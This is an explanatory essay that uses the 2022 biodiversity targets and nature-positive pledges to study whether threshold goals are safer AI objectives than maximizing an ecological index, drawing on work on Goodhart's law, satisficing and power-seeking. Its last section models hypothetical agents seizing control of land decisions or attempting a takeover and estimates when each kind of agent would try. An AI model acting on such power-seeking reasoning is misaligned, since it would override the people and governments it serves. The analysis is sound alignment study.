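# Biodiversity targets as bounded goals: the Kunming-Montreal framework, nature-positive pledges and the safety of AI objectives

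## What the 2022 biodiversity targets and the nature-positive goal ask for

In December 2022 governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework (GBF), an international agreement to halt and reverse the loss of species and ecosystems. Several of its targets set a level to reach by a given date. The best known is to conserve at least 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. It is an open question whether a capable AI system would be safer pursuing goals of that form than maximizing an ecological index, a single number that summarizes many measurements of nature. The answer depends partly on what the targets require, which is much more than their headline numbers.

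### The Convention and its framework

The GBF is the current strategic plan of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty that opened for signature at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro and entered into force in December 1993. The treaty aims to conserve biodiversity, use its components sustainably, and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It has 196 members, known as Parties. The United States and the Vatican have not joined, though both sent delegates to the Montreal meeting that adopted the GBF, according to the Convention's press release, *COP15* (2022).

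The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) sets out an overall vision for 2050 of "living in harmony with nature", a mission for 2030 to "halt and reverse biodiversity loss", four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. Goal A concerns ecosystems, species and genetic diversity. The other three concern sustainable use, the sharing of benefits, and money and other means of implementation. Eight of the targets deal with threats to nature, five with people's needs and ten with tools and implementation. Governments are supposed to complete the actions in the targets by 2030, and the results should make the 2050 goals attainable.

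The framework's goals and targets follow a list of 18 considerations that govern how to read the rest of the text. Under one of them, the goals and targets are "global in nature", and each Party contributes according to its "national circumstances, priorities and capabilities". So the 30 per cent figure applies to the planet as a whole, and no clause assigns any country a share of it.

No clause penalizes failure either. The Parties agreed to review progress in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". Their February 2025 decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2025), added that the review would have "no focus on individual Parties" and would rest mainly on countries' reports about themselves. Before the first review, Landry, Kok and colleagues pointed out in *Operationalizing the biodiversity Global Review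 to strengthen CBD effectiveness* (2026) that it is uncertain whether the national plans add up to the global targets. That review concluded in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), governments noted "with deep concern" that they will miss the 2030 targets unless they rapidly speed up. Their response, the Yerevan Pathway, sets no new targets, according to Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026), so the 2022 wording still stands.

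Negotiators wrote the targets for governments that would interpret them, argue about them and sometimes miss them without penalty. Wording that works tolerably under those conditions may not work as the objective of an AI system that optimizes hard for whatever its instructions contain.

### The wording of the targets

Target 3, commonly known as 30x30, is a single sentence of 106 words. The date and the quantity take up the first 23.

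The quantity is really two quantities: at least 30 per cent of land and inland waters, and at least 30 per cent of marine and coastal areas. Extra forest reserves cannot make up for a shortfall at sea, although they can make up for a shortfall in lakes and rivers, which share a total with the land. When governments adopted the target, about 17 per cent of land and 10 per cent of the sea had protection, by the figures in the Convention on Biological Diversity's press release. (How the world got to those figures, and how an earlier round of area targets fared, is a separate story. So is the origin of the number 30.)

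The next phrase, "especially areas of particular importance for biodiversity", gives some places priority without attaching a number. The words "effectively conserved and managed" mean that drawing boundaries on a map is not enough to meet the target. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Consolidated guidance notes for the targets of the Kunming-Montreal Biodiversity Framework* (2024) explain that managers must make positive outcomes for biodiversity their primary objective, with adequate resources and consistent monitoring. Formal protected areas count toward the total, as do "other effective area-based conservation measures" (OECMs), which are places outside formal protection whose management still delivers lasting conservation, such as a forest that a water utility keeps intact to protect its supply. The guidance treats indigenous and traditional territories as a third route.

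The areas must also form systems that are "ecologically representative, well-connected and equitably governed". In the guidance, "representative" means containing adequate samples of the full range of existing ecosystems, so protecting 30 per cent of the land would not be enough if all of it were ice and desert. "Well-connected" means that corridors link the areas. "Equitably governed" means that the people affected can take part in decisions and that burdens and benefits are shared fairly. A planner could measure the percentage on a satellite map, but somebody has to judge whether the samples are adequate and the sharing is fair, and the text gives no figure for either.

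The sentence closes with limits on how governments may reach the total. Any use of the areas, such as hunting or fishing, must be "fully consistent with conservation outcomes", and governments must respect the rights of indigenous peoples and local communities, "including over their traditional territories". Such conditions are side constraints, which restrict how a goal may be pursued and cannot be outweighed by progress toward it. The list of general considerations reinforces the rights condition by requiring "free, prior and informed consent", but also softens it because that consent operates "in accordance with relevant national legislation", which varies widely between countries.

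Target 2 also uses 30 per cent, but as the minimum share of degraded ecosystems that should be "under effective restoration" by 2030. Under the guidance, effective work must have begun by then, but the areas need not have recovered, because restoration takes a long time. The amount of land involved depends on which definition of "degraded" a government picks. Estimates of the share of the world's land that is degraded run from 20 to 40 per cent, so the target could mean work on 6 per cent of all land or on 12 per cent.

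Target 1 requires governments to put "all areas" under spatial planning or other effective management and to bring the loss of places of high biodiversity importance "close to zero by 2030". It does not specify how close to zero or which places count. According to guidance from the Convention on Biological Diversity, no single definition of these places exists, and each country identifies its own. The target limits the rate of loss at the deadline but not the total lost before then, so a country could clear a great deal of forest and still comply if the clearing had nearly stopped by 2030.

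Target 4 contains no figure, and its only date is the general deadline for all the targets. It calls for "urgent management actions" to halt human-induced extinction of known threatened species, to "significantly reduce extinction risk" and to maintain genetic diversity. The numbers for species are in Goal A, where governments undertake to reduce the extinction rate and risk of all species tenfold by 2050, but name no starting year. The GBF's background section puts the present extinction rate at "at least tens to hundreds of times" its average over the past 10 million years, so a tenfold cut might bring it back to that average or leave it tens of times higher. Governments also promise in Goal A to substantially increase the area of natural ecosystems and to bring wild populations to "healthy and resilient levels", which the goal does not define.

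These commitments differ in logical form, and the differences matter more for an AI objective than the subject matter does.

| Form | What counts as success | Examples in the GBF |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold goal | A quantity reaches a stated level; going further earns nothing | 30 per cent conserved (Target 3); 30 per cent of degraded areas under restoration (Target 2); loss "close to zero" (Target 1, with a vague level); extinction rate cut tenfold (Goal A) |
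| Range goal | A quantity stays between a lower and an upper level; too much is also failure | "High ecological integrity" (Target 1), on the guidance's definition |
| Direction of change | A quantity moves the right way by an unstated amount | "Significantly reduce extinction risk" (Target 4); more natural ecosystem area (Goal A) |
| Side constraint | The pursuit of other goals stays within limits | Indigenous rights (Targets 1 and 3); sustainable use only (Target 3) |
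| Open-ended aspiration | No agreed test | "Living in harmony with nature" (the 2050 vision) |

The GBF's text never states a range goal outright. The goal comes from the guidance notes, where an ecosystem has integrity when its main characteristics stay "within their natural ranges of variation" and it can recover from most disturbances. By that definition, a river loses integrity if its nutrient levels are far above or far below usual.

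Classing Target 3 as a threshold goal takes some interpretation. Leaving aside Target 1's "close to zero", seven of the 23 targets carry a numerical level, and all but one of those (the halving of food waste in Target 16) put "at least" in front of it. "At least 30 per cent" sets a minimum, so it rules out 29 per cent and permits 60. Let *a* be the share of land that governments conserve and *V*(*a*) the value that an objective gives to it. The wording settles only that a share below 0.30 counts as failure. Above that point *V* could be flat, which makes a threshold goal, or it could keep climbing, in which case the goal is to conserve as much as possible, with 0.30 as the minimum. The rest of the framework, if anything, supports the second reading, since Goal A calls for still more natural area by 2050. Anyone who turned Target 3 into a threshold objective for an AI system would therefore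 have to specify that *V* is flat above 0.30, because the target's wording does not.

### Four ways for a goal to be bounded

People who describe such targets as "bounded" may have any of four properties in mind, and a goal can have one without the others.

A goal can be limited in level, as Target 3 is on the flat reading, or in time. The GBF is less limited in time than it looks, because the areas must be in place by 2030 and then maintained, with no end date. An OECM qualifies only if its management achieves "positive and sustained long-term outcomes", and a government that conserved 30 per cent of its land on the last day of 2030 and reopened it to logging the next day would have defeated the purpose.

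A goal can also be limited by area. Target 3 concerns a share of the planet, whereas Target 1 covers the whole area of every country, though only for planning. Locke, Rockström and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature Positive* that there is disagreement over whether the GBF covers waters beyond national jurisdiction, which make up almost two-thirds of the ocean. If it does not, the 30 per cent is a share of roughly a third of the ocean rather than all of it.

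Finally, a goal can restrict the permitted means through side constraints. Targets 1 and 3 contain their own clauses on indigenous rights, while Target 2 relies on the general considerations at the front of the document. Pasting Target 2 alone into an AI system's instructions would therefore omit that protection.

A goal can be limited in some of the four ways (level, area, time and means) and not in others. The invented instruction "Make this one pond as rich in species as possible by next June, without buying in any fish" limits area, time and means, but not level. "Conserve 30 per cent of the world's land", with nothing after it, limits level but not means, and it would allow evictions on a vast scale. The pond instruction is the one that maximizes, but it does not seem the more dangerous of the two.

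### The nature-positive goal

"Nature positive" is a simpler slogan used alongside the GBF. In the Nature Positive Initiative's *What is Nature Positive*, the goal is to "halt and reverse nature loss by 2030 on a 2020 baseline" and to achieve full recovery by 2050. The Initiative, which 27 conservation organizations, institutes and business and finance coalitions launched in 2023, also describes the goal more plainly as more nature in the world in 2030 than in 2020, and continued recovery after that.

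The idea comes from a 2021 paper by the conservationist Harvey Locke and colleagues, *A Nature-Positive World*, which presented it as a counterpart to carbon neutrality, a single simple aim that governments and companies could unite behind. In March 2022 the heads of 17 conservation, research, finance and business bodies asked the GBF's negotiators to adopt it. Their statement, *The Measurable Nature Positive Goal for the CBD Mission* (2022), proposed a mission that included the words "more nature in 2030 than 2020". The negotiators kept "halt and reverse biodiversity loss" but left out both the slogan and the comparison with 2020. Locke and colleagues now describe the GBF's mission as the nature-positive goal "in all but name". That is a fair description of the mission's direction, but the mission lacks the baseline needed to check the result.

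A baseline is the state against which people measure a gain or a loss. The two common kinds are the state at a fixed date, such as 2020, and a counterfactual, which is a forecast of what would have happened otherwise. If a forest shrinks from 100 hectares to 90, it has lost 10 hectares against the fixed date, but it has gained 10 against a forecast of 80. The nature-positive goal uses a fixed date, which is the stricter choice when nature is in decline.

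The goal of having "more nature in 2030 than in 2020" is bounded only from below. Any gain, however small, meets it, and no amount of nature is too much or even enough to stop at, since recovery is supposed to continue after 2030. The goal is a threshold with a very low bar when treated as a test to pass in 2030, but as guidance on what to do past that threshold, it is a direction with no end point.

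The condition also applies to a total. The 2022 statement uses the phrase "zero net loss", and Locke and colleagues accept that some species and ecosystems may be no better off in 2030, provided that nature as a whole is. Mongabay's *New paper urges shift to nature positivity to restore Earth* (2021) reports the same concession in the 2021 paper, that some near-term loss is inevitable while people still need food. When gains in one place can cancel losses in another, the goal works like the planning rules known as no net loss and net gain. Under these rules, a developer must compensate for a project's damage with gains elsewhere, called offsets, that equal the damage or exceed it by a set margin.

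"Full recovery by 2050" is harder to classify, because it depends on what state nature is supposed to recover to. If recovery means returning to a described condition, it can be completed, and the goal has an upper limit. Locke and colleagues offer parts of such a description. They want to bring the planet back to "Holocene-like stability", the Holocene being the mild 12,000 years in which farming and cities arose. For landscapes that people have partly transformed, they propose at least 80 per cent of natural river flow. For cities and farmland, where full restoration is impractical, they propose native vegetation on at least 20 per cent of the area. They also count culling overabundant native animals as a gain, which makes part of their goal a range goal. If figures like these defined recovery, the planet could count as fully recovered while still being far from untouched.

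But the slogan contains none of those figures, and *Nature positive for people and planet*, a paper by Earth Commission scientists, concludes that the 2021 goals need more specific quantitative targets. Without them, an agent told to achieve "full recovery" would have to choose the reference state itself, and it could choose a world without farms.

### Ecological indices and index maximization

"More nature" also leaves open how to measure it. *The Measurable Nature Positive Goal for the CBD Mission* lists 13 things to track, including river integrity, natural fire regimes, habitat extent, species abundance and genetic diversity, but gives no rule for combining them. If rivers improve while extinction risk worsens, we can't tell from the list alone whether there is more nature or less. The Nature Positive Initiative was still finalizing a standard set of metrics in April 2026, according to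 its *New paper highlights need to measure progress towards Nature Positive* (2026).

A single answer usually comes from an ecological index. The GBF's monitoring scheme includes several, such as the Red List Index, which tracks extinction risk across groups of species, and the Ecosystem Integrity Index. As a simplified example, the warden of a wetland might count herons, frogs and orchids, set each 2020 count equal to 100, and average the three. If herons later stand at 200, frogs at 100 and orchids at 30, the index is (200 + 100 + 30) / 3 = 110. By this measure the wetland has more nature than it had in 2020, even though most of its orchids are gone.

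Under index maximization, a higher index is always better, with no upper limit. For a system with that objective, 110 is better than 109, and if the herons double again to 400, the index rises to about 177, which is better still. A threshold goal might be to keep the index at 100 or more. The wetland already meets that goal, so more herons would not improve the result. A range goal might require each species to stay between 80 and 150. The same wetland would fail that goal because it has too many herons and too few orchids.

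All three objectives describe what an agent is trying to achieve, which is separate from how it chooses among plans. An agent satisfices when it takes an option that is good enough by some stated standard instead of searching for the best one available. It could do this with any of the three objectives, given such a standard.

The index is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which here is a healthy wetland. Replacing maximization with a threshold removes the reason to keep breeding more herons, but it doesn't protect the orchids, because an average of 110 meets the threshold without them.

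## Theory: why maximizing an ecological index can go wrong, and what a threshold changes

A heron count can be a fair guide to the health of a wetland until somebody tries hard to raise it. The count may then go up for reasons that have little to do with health. The economist Charles Goodhart made a general version of this point in 1975. The popular form, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

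Goodhart's law is too sweeping as stated, since some measures work well as targets. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes several mechanisms behind the law, two of which apply directly to ecological indices. In the "regressional" form, the proxy and the goal are only partly correlated, so the option with the best score tends to be worse than its score suggests. In the "extremal" form, optimization pushes the world outside the range in which the correlation held. Among ordinary wetlands, those with more herons may be healthier, but at ten times any natural density the birds could foul the water and eat most of the frogs. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, so a planner who has only tested an index cautiously knows little about how it will perform under strong optimization.

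### Measured gain and true gain

Suppose a planning program scores a very large number of restoration plans by how much each would raise an index. Call the measured gain *M*, the true gain *G* and the error *X*, so that *M* = *G* + *X*. The program selects for high *M*, but the people who run it want high *G*.

If true gains and errors are independent and both follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve), centred on zero, the expected true gain is half the measured gain. The two parts of the score have identical distributions, so a high total gives no reason to credit one part more than the other. A plan that scores 2 points delivers 1 on average, and a plan that scores 10 delivers 5. A higher score still means a better plan on average, however hard the program optimizes. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of outcome benign.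 In this case, a threshold would only reduce the expected true gain.

Their general formula also covers errors that move with the true gain or against it. If *a* is the variance of the true gain, *b* the variance of the error and *c* the covariance between them, the expected true gain is the measured gain times (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). If *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so each extra point on the index goes with an expected true loss of a quarter of a point. In that case the errors are large, and the plans with the most inflated scores do real damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that true gains vary more than errors do. Anyone relying on the benign result for an ecological index would first have to check that assumption.

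The result also changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the program scores 999 of every 1,000 plans exactly right. In the remaining plan, a modelling fault, such as counting the same flock repeatedly, adds anything from 50 points to many thousands. True gains still average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the average true gain for an agent that picks at random among all plans scoring above a cutoff.

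| Cutoff for measured gain | Average true gain with normal errors | Average true gain with rare, huge errors | Share of faulty plans above the cutoff (rare, huge errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | under 1% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.0 | practically 100% |

At low cutoffs, the program with the occasional fault gives better results because its scores are nearly always right. By a cutoff of 4, almost every plan that passes has a faulty score, and at 10 the agent does no better than picking a plan at random.

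Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true gain and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true gain falls back to the average over all plans as the cutoff rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true gains have no upper limit, the expected true gain instead grows without limit. They add in a footnote that choosing at random above a cutoff could describe a satisficing agent, which stops at "good enough". Such an agent can therefore also fail in the heavy-tailed case if its cutoff is very high.

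In the example, a threshold of 2.5 protects against rare, huge errors because it secures 2.4 points, while a cutoff of 10 secures none. A threshold of 4 would have been too high to protect anything. With normal errors, the threshold of 2.5 yields only 1.5 points instead of 5.1.

More recent work shows that it is harder to tell which situation a planner is in. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that the outcome depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal. It distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi then dropped the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. In their example, the true gain cannot fall below zero, and the largest errors tend to occur where the true gain is smallest, so pushing the score up drives the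 expected true gain towards zero. Oddly, lighter-tailed errors make the fall steeper. At one setting, a tenfold rise in the score cuts the expected true gain about a hundredfold, and with a lighter tail, about a thousandfold. A planner therefore needs to know which plans the errors attach to as well as how heavy the tails are.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on these results to argue, as a matter of policy, that optimization needs a principled limit. Because developers cannot write down everything they want, the paper argues, they cannot measure how far a proxy departs from it or find the breaking point in advance. The paper treats the strong form as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement, since the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can be sure that a given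 threshold lies below it either. A threshold is probably easiest to defend when it is set near conditions that people have already observed, such as the 2020 state of the wetland, because over that range somebody could compare the index with the marsh itself.

AI research offers some evidence on tails, though little of it carries over to ecology. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, which are programs that score an AI system's answers in place of a human judge. They examined the scores for 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 sequences from a language model, and found that most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They warn that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and that the scores used to train future systems could have heavier tails.

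They also argue that limiting the score of each outcome prevents the catastrophic failure, but limiting the *average* score may not. An agent that is penalized for departing from its usual behaviour can reach a high average by behaving as usual nearly all the time and, very rarely, producing something with an enormous score. Similarly, a conservation agency that wants an average of 150 herons over 1,000 wetlands could meet its target with a count of 100 at 999 of them and 50,100 at the last. Counting no more than 200 birds from any single wetland would prevent this, but a ceiling on the overall average would not.

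### What the index leaves out

So far this section has treated the gap between index and goal as an error without specifying its cause. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the gap to the index omitting things people value. Their model has four main assumptions.

- The state of the world consists of *L* attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them.
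- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some, so that once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The agent's objective rises with some of the attributes but does not depend on the others at all, and the agent pursues it as far as it can go.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If any omitted attribute were above its bound, the agent could give up a little of it to gain a little more of one the objective includes. Their main theorem states that utility eventually falls below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world a long way in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. They show that the second condition is also necessary for such a guarantee. Diminishing returns are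 one way to satisfy it. For example, the tenth thousand herons add less to the wetland than the first thousand did, and require at least as many resources. The result doesn't depend on the algorithm the agent uses or on which attributes the designer chose to include.

Their example is a system that recommends online content, but the same numbers work for a marsh. Suppose people value herons, frogs, orchids and clean water, each measured on its own scale, and total value is the sum of the four amounts. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Total value is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5. Now suppose the agent is given an index that adds up only herons and frogs, which starts at 10. The agent can raise the index to 14.1 by increasing herons and frogs to 7.07 each, but this uses up all the resources and leaves orchids and clean water at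 zero. Total value falls by 29 per cent even though the index rises by 41 per cent.

Suppose instead that the goal is an index of at least 12. Herons and frogs at 6 each meet it and leave enough resources to keep orchids and clean water at about 3.7 each, for a total value of 19.5. The theorem no longer applies, because it requires an objective that keeps rising. But a marsh with 6 herons, 6 frogs and nothing else meets the goal just as well, with a total value of 12. The threshold removes the pressure that forces the omitted attributes to their minimum, but they can still end up there. The outcome depends on how the agent chooses among the states that meet the goal.

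Two of the assumptions fit nature imperfectly. Utility can fall without limit only if an omitted attribute can become bad enough, but a species count can't fall below zero. In the marsh the damage stopped at 14.1. Whether that understates the harm depends on how bad people think an extinction is, which the simple sum doesn't capture. The model also predicts the worst results when every gain requires a loss elsewhere, which is often not the case on degraded land. Replanting a bare hillside can bring more birds, more insects and cleaner water together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in their recommendation example, where utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. This pattern favours stopping early but doesn't show where to stop.

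Real ecological indices normally leave things out. The Living Planet Index, probably the best known, covers mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Ritchie (2026) notes in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that it doesn't yet include invertebrates or plants. An agent that maximized the index would have no direct reason to keep any orchid or bee. It would have indirect reasons, since many birds eat insects and most animals depend on plants, but those would protect only the insects and plants that the counted animals need.

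Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies, neither of which caps the index. The first is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the index is a gain in utility, but nobody has a full list of what was omitted. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it always contains whatever matters most at the margin. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the revisions and does not obstruct them. If the agent might waste things, they find that the only policy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy a great deal of something unlisted for a tiny gain in the index. A threshold would not prevent this, because the agent could do the damage before reaching it.

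### Swaps inside an index

A species can also nearly disappear without lowering an index that includes it. Many ecological indices use a geometric mean, which for two species is the square root of the product of their numbers. Two species at 100 each have a geometric mean of 100. If one rises to 10,000 and the other falls to a single animal, the geometric mean is still 100, the square root of 10,000 × 1. The geometric mean is nonetheless stricter than an ordinary average, which would rise from 100 to about 5,000.

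The Living Planet Index averages proportional changes across almost 36,000 monitored animal populations. The conservation organization WWF conceived it in 1997, at first as a communication tool, according to *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*. It is now one of the lower-tier indicators in the GBF's monitoring scheme. Its latest value is an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022, which newspapers often misread as a loss of 73 per cent of the world's wild animals. About half of the monitored populations declined, while just as many grew or held steady, according to Our World in Data (2026).

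Puurtinen, Elo and Kotiaho (2022) explain in *The Living Planet Index does not measure abundance* how the index is calculated. For each population, this year's number is divided by last year's, and the base-10 logarithm of the result is taken. These logarithms are averaged, and last year's index is multiplied by 10 raised to the power of that average. If two populations start at 100 animals each, and one grows tenfold while the other shrinks to a tenth, the logarithms are +1 and −1. Their average is zero, so the index doesn't change, although the total number of animals rises from 200 to 1,010. If the first population instead grows to 190 and the second still falls to 10, the total stays at 200 but the index falls by 56 per cent.

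A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so in principle gains in other populations cannot offset an extinction. The Living Planet Index lacks this protection for practical reasons. When a population's records contain a zero, the method adds 1 per cent of the population's average to every value, as Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) explain in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*. A population with two records, 100 and 0, is therefore entered as 100.5 and 0.5, a 201-fold fall. In an index of two equally weighted populations, a 201-fold rise in the other would cancel the disappearance.

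A few populations can greatly change the index's average. Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020) reanalysed its data in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*. Across 14,700 populations, the average decline since 1970 was more than 50 per cent. When they removed the 354 populations (2.4 per cent) with the steepest declines, the average became a slight increase. Removing the 2.4 per cent with the steepest growth instead deepened the decline to 71 per cent. They also fitted a statistical model to separate extreme trends from typical ones, which put about 1 per cent of populations in clusters of extreme decline, losing on average 98 per cent of their numbers a year, and 0.4 per cent in clusters of extreme growth. The other 98.6 per cent had no overall trend, although some groups within them were falling markedly, particularly in the Indo-Pacific.

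Murali, de Oliveira Caetano and colleagues (2022), in one of several replies, *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, objected that the reanalysis trimmed only one end of the distribution. Using a newer dataset, they removed 3.1 per cent of populations, half from each end, and the decline fell only from 67 per cent to 65. They had to remove 43.3 per cent before it disappeared. Leung and colleagues answered with a simulation in which most populations were stable, 5 per cent were in extreme decline and 2.5 per cent in extreme growth. The simulation produced much the same pattern, so the two-sided test can't distinguish a general decline from a few extreme ones.

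Loreau, Cardinale and colleagues (2022) made a different criticism in *Do not downplay biodiversity loss*, that statistics built from year-to-year changes can miss slow trends. For example, North America lost 29 per cent of its birds in 48 years, which is only about 0.7 per cent a year. Leung and colleagues replied that with 14,700 populations they could have detected a general decline as small as 0.2 per cent a year.

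The argument over how badly nature is doing remains unsettled, but the index's sensitivity to a few populations is not in dispute. Murali and colleagues reproduced the original reversal on their larger dataset by removing the 3.1 per cent of populations in steepest decline. Toszogyova and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which four records of one declining viper population, from 1974 to 1977, represented all the reptiles and amphibians of the Palearctic (Europe, North Africa and most of Asia). Removing those records changed the region's final index value from 17 per cent below its 1970 level to 72 per cent above it. The global calculation now excludes that population, but other groups are still represented by a single population.

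An agent told to maximize the index would have reason to focus on populations like these, since rescuing one thinly monitored population could raise the score with less effort than halting slow declines across thousands. The extreme populations also tend to have the poorest data. When Leung and colleagues dropped every population with fewer than ten records, all but two of the extreme clusters vanished. They don't think sampling error can fully explain this, but the pattern is worryingly similar to the example of the faulty plans, in which the most extreme scores were also the least trustworthy.

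Geometric averaging is still a reasonable way to describe trends. Toszogyova and colleagues defend it because populations grow and shrink by multiplication, so in a stable system a doubling in one place ought to balance a halving in another. But when the average becomes an objective, a tenfold rise in one species makes up for the loss of nine-tenths of another. Changing the formula only changes how large a gain in one species offsets a given loss in another. Leung and colleagues observe that an index of total numbers could show no change if one species doubled and another went extinct, and they attribute this problem to species not being interchangeable units.

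### A threshold on the whole, or a floor for each part

A threshold on the index still lets a surplus of one species make up for a shortage of another, at the same exchange rate. For example, 10,000 of one species and 1 of the other meet the target "Keep the geometric mean at 100 or above". A floor for each species prevents this, because every species has to meet its own minimum. The table compares five objectives for two species across three possible outcomes.

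| Objective | 100 and 100 (index 100) | 10,000 and 1 (index 100) | 10,000 and 80 (index 894) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible index | Beaten by 894 | Beaten by 894 | Preferred |
| Index of at least 100 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| At least 80 of each species | Acceptable | Fails | Acceptable |
| Highest index, with at least 80 of each | Beaten by 894 | Fails | Preferred |
| Between 80 and 150 of each species | Acceptable | Fails | Fails |

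Bounding a goal is therefore a different protection from forbidding trade-offs between its parts. A threshold on the index bounds the goal but still allows the swap. Maximizing the index subject to a floor for each species prevents the swap but leaves the goal unbounded, so the agent keeps adding to the first species at the expense of whatever the index omits. Requiring only that each species meet its floor gives both protections. Setting a range for each species does too, and it also keeps any species from becoming too abundant.

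Floors have drawbacks too. They protect only the species on the list, and each one relies on a separate count that may be wrong. A set of floors can also be impossible to meet. In the marsh with four attributes, a floor of 5 for each is just attainable, but a floor of 6 is not. An agent given only a list of floors then has no guidance on which one to break.

The biodiversity commitments of 2022 include both floors and conditions on totals. Target 3's separate minimums for land and sea work as floors, and Target 4 comes closest to a floor for each threatened species. Goal A's cut in the extinction rate and the nature-positive goal apply to totals, so governments could achieve either while particular species died out.

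## Theory: what a capable agent would do with a threshold goal

A threshold goal gives no reward for additional herons once the count reaches its target, but an agent may have other reasons to keep acting. How much more it does depends on how it chooses among plans.

### Satisficing and the probability of success

The idea of settling for "good enough" comes from the study of human choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 2010, a reprint of a 1955 paper), the economist Herbert Simon objected that other economists credited people with far more information and computing power than they have. He proposed instead that a person sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Somebody selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer at or above that price. The seller raises the level if good offers come easily and lowers it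 if none arrive. Simon soon named this behaviour "satisficing".

The seller's rule limits the goal, since any price above $15,000 is acceptable, and the search, which ends at the first acceptable offer. AI theorists have often kept the limit on the goal but dropped the limit on the search, because a capable agent could compare a million plans with hardly any effort.

Suppose an agent has the goal of conserving at least 30 per cent of the world's land by the end of 2030, and scores success as 1 and failure as 0. A plan's expected score is then its probability of success. Suppose also that buying land, compensating farmers and negotiating with governments would succeed with probability 0.95, while seizing control of land decisions so that nobody can back out would succeed with probability 0.999. An agent that maximizes its expected score would seize control, for a gain of 0.049. Although conserving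 more than 30 per cent adds nothing to the agent's score, any increase in the probability of reaching 30 per cent raises its expected score.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised this objection in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes his argument that an agent that has apparently made ten paperclips always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by stopping. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion" because the agent turns more and more resources into equipment for a modest goal.

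The same could happen with 30x30. Suppose the agent has apparently reached 30 per cent but sees a 0.1 per cent chance that mapping errors hide a shortfall. Each new survey would halve that chance by finding errors in time to correct them. The first survey adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of success, the next 0.025, then 0.0125, and the gain never reaches zero. If the agent's objective has no penalty for using resources, it keeps launching satellites, even though the target limits how much land it needs to protect. If each survey carries a penalty equivalent to 0.01 percentage points, the agent stops after three.

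Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to aim above 30 per cent, even if the objective gives no extra credit for exceeding it. If the final share conserved is normally distributed around the planned share with a standard deviation of one percentage point, aiming for exactly 30 per cent succeeds half the time. Aiming for 32 per cent succeeds 97.7 per cent of the time, and aiming for 33 per cent succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

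### How strong the temptation is

A threshold is still useful. If ordinary restoration would bring an index to 150, a successful takeover to 1,500 and a failed takeover to zero, an agent that maximizes the index without limit attempts the takeover when the chance of success is above 10 per cent. The threshold agent, which already has a 95 per cent chance of meeting its threshold by ordinary means, attempts it only if the chance is above 95 per cent. This is a large difference for a system that people could probably stop.

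The protection weakens as the target gets harder, because the agent attempts a takeover whenever that is more likely to succeed than the ordinary plan. Governments are already behind on the 2030 targets. If the ordinary plan for 30x30 has a 20 per cent chance of success, the threshold agent attempts a takeover that has any better chance than that. An easy threshold is therefore safer than an ambitious one, which is a problem for a framework that aims to reverse the decline of nature.

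Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion from a more abstract model. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but finds that it may have little predictive value, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals cannot always rank its options by how much power they bring. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In the land example, these are the agents whose takeover plan really does succeed 999 times in 1,000.

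Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent may not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He argues that the arguments he reviews fail to establish the third claim.

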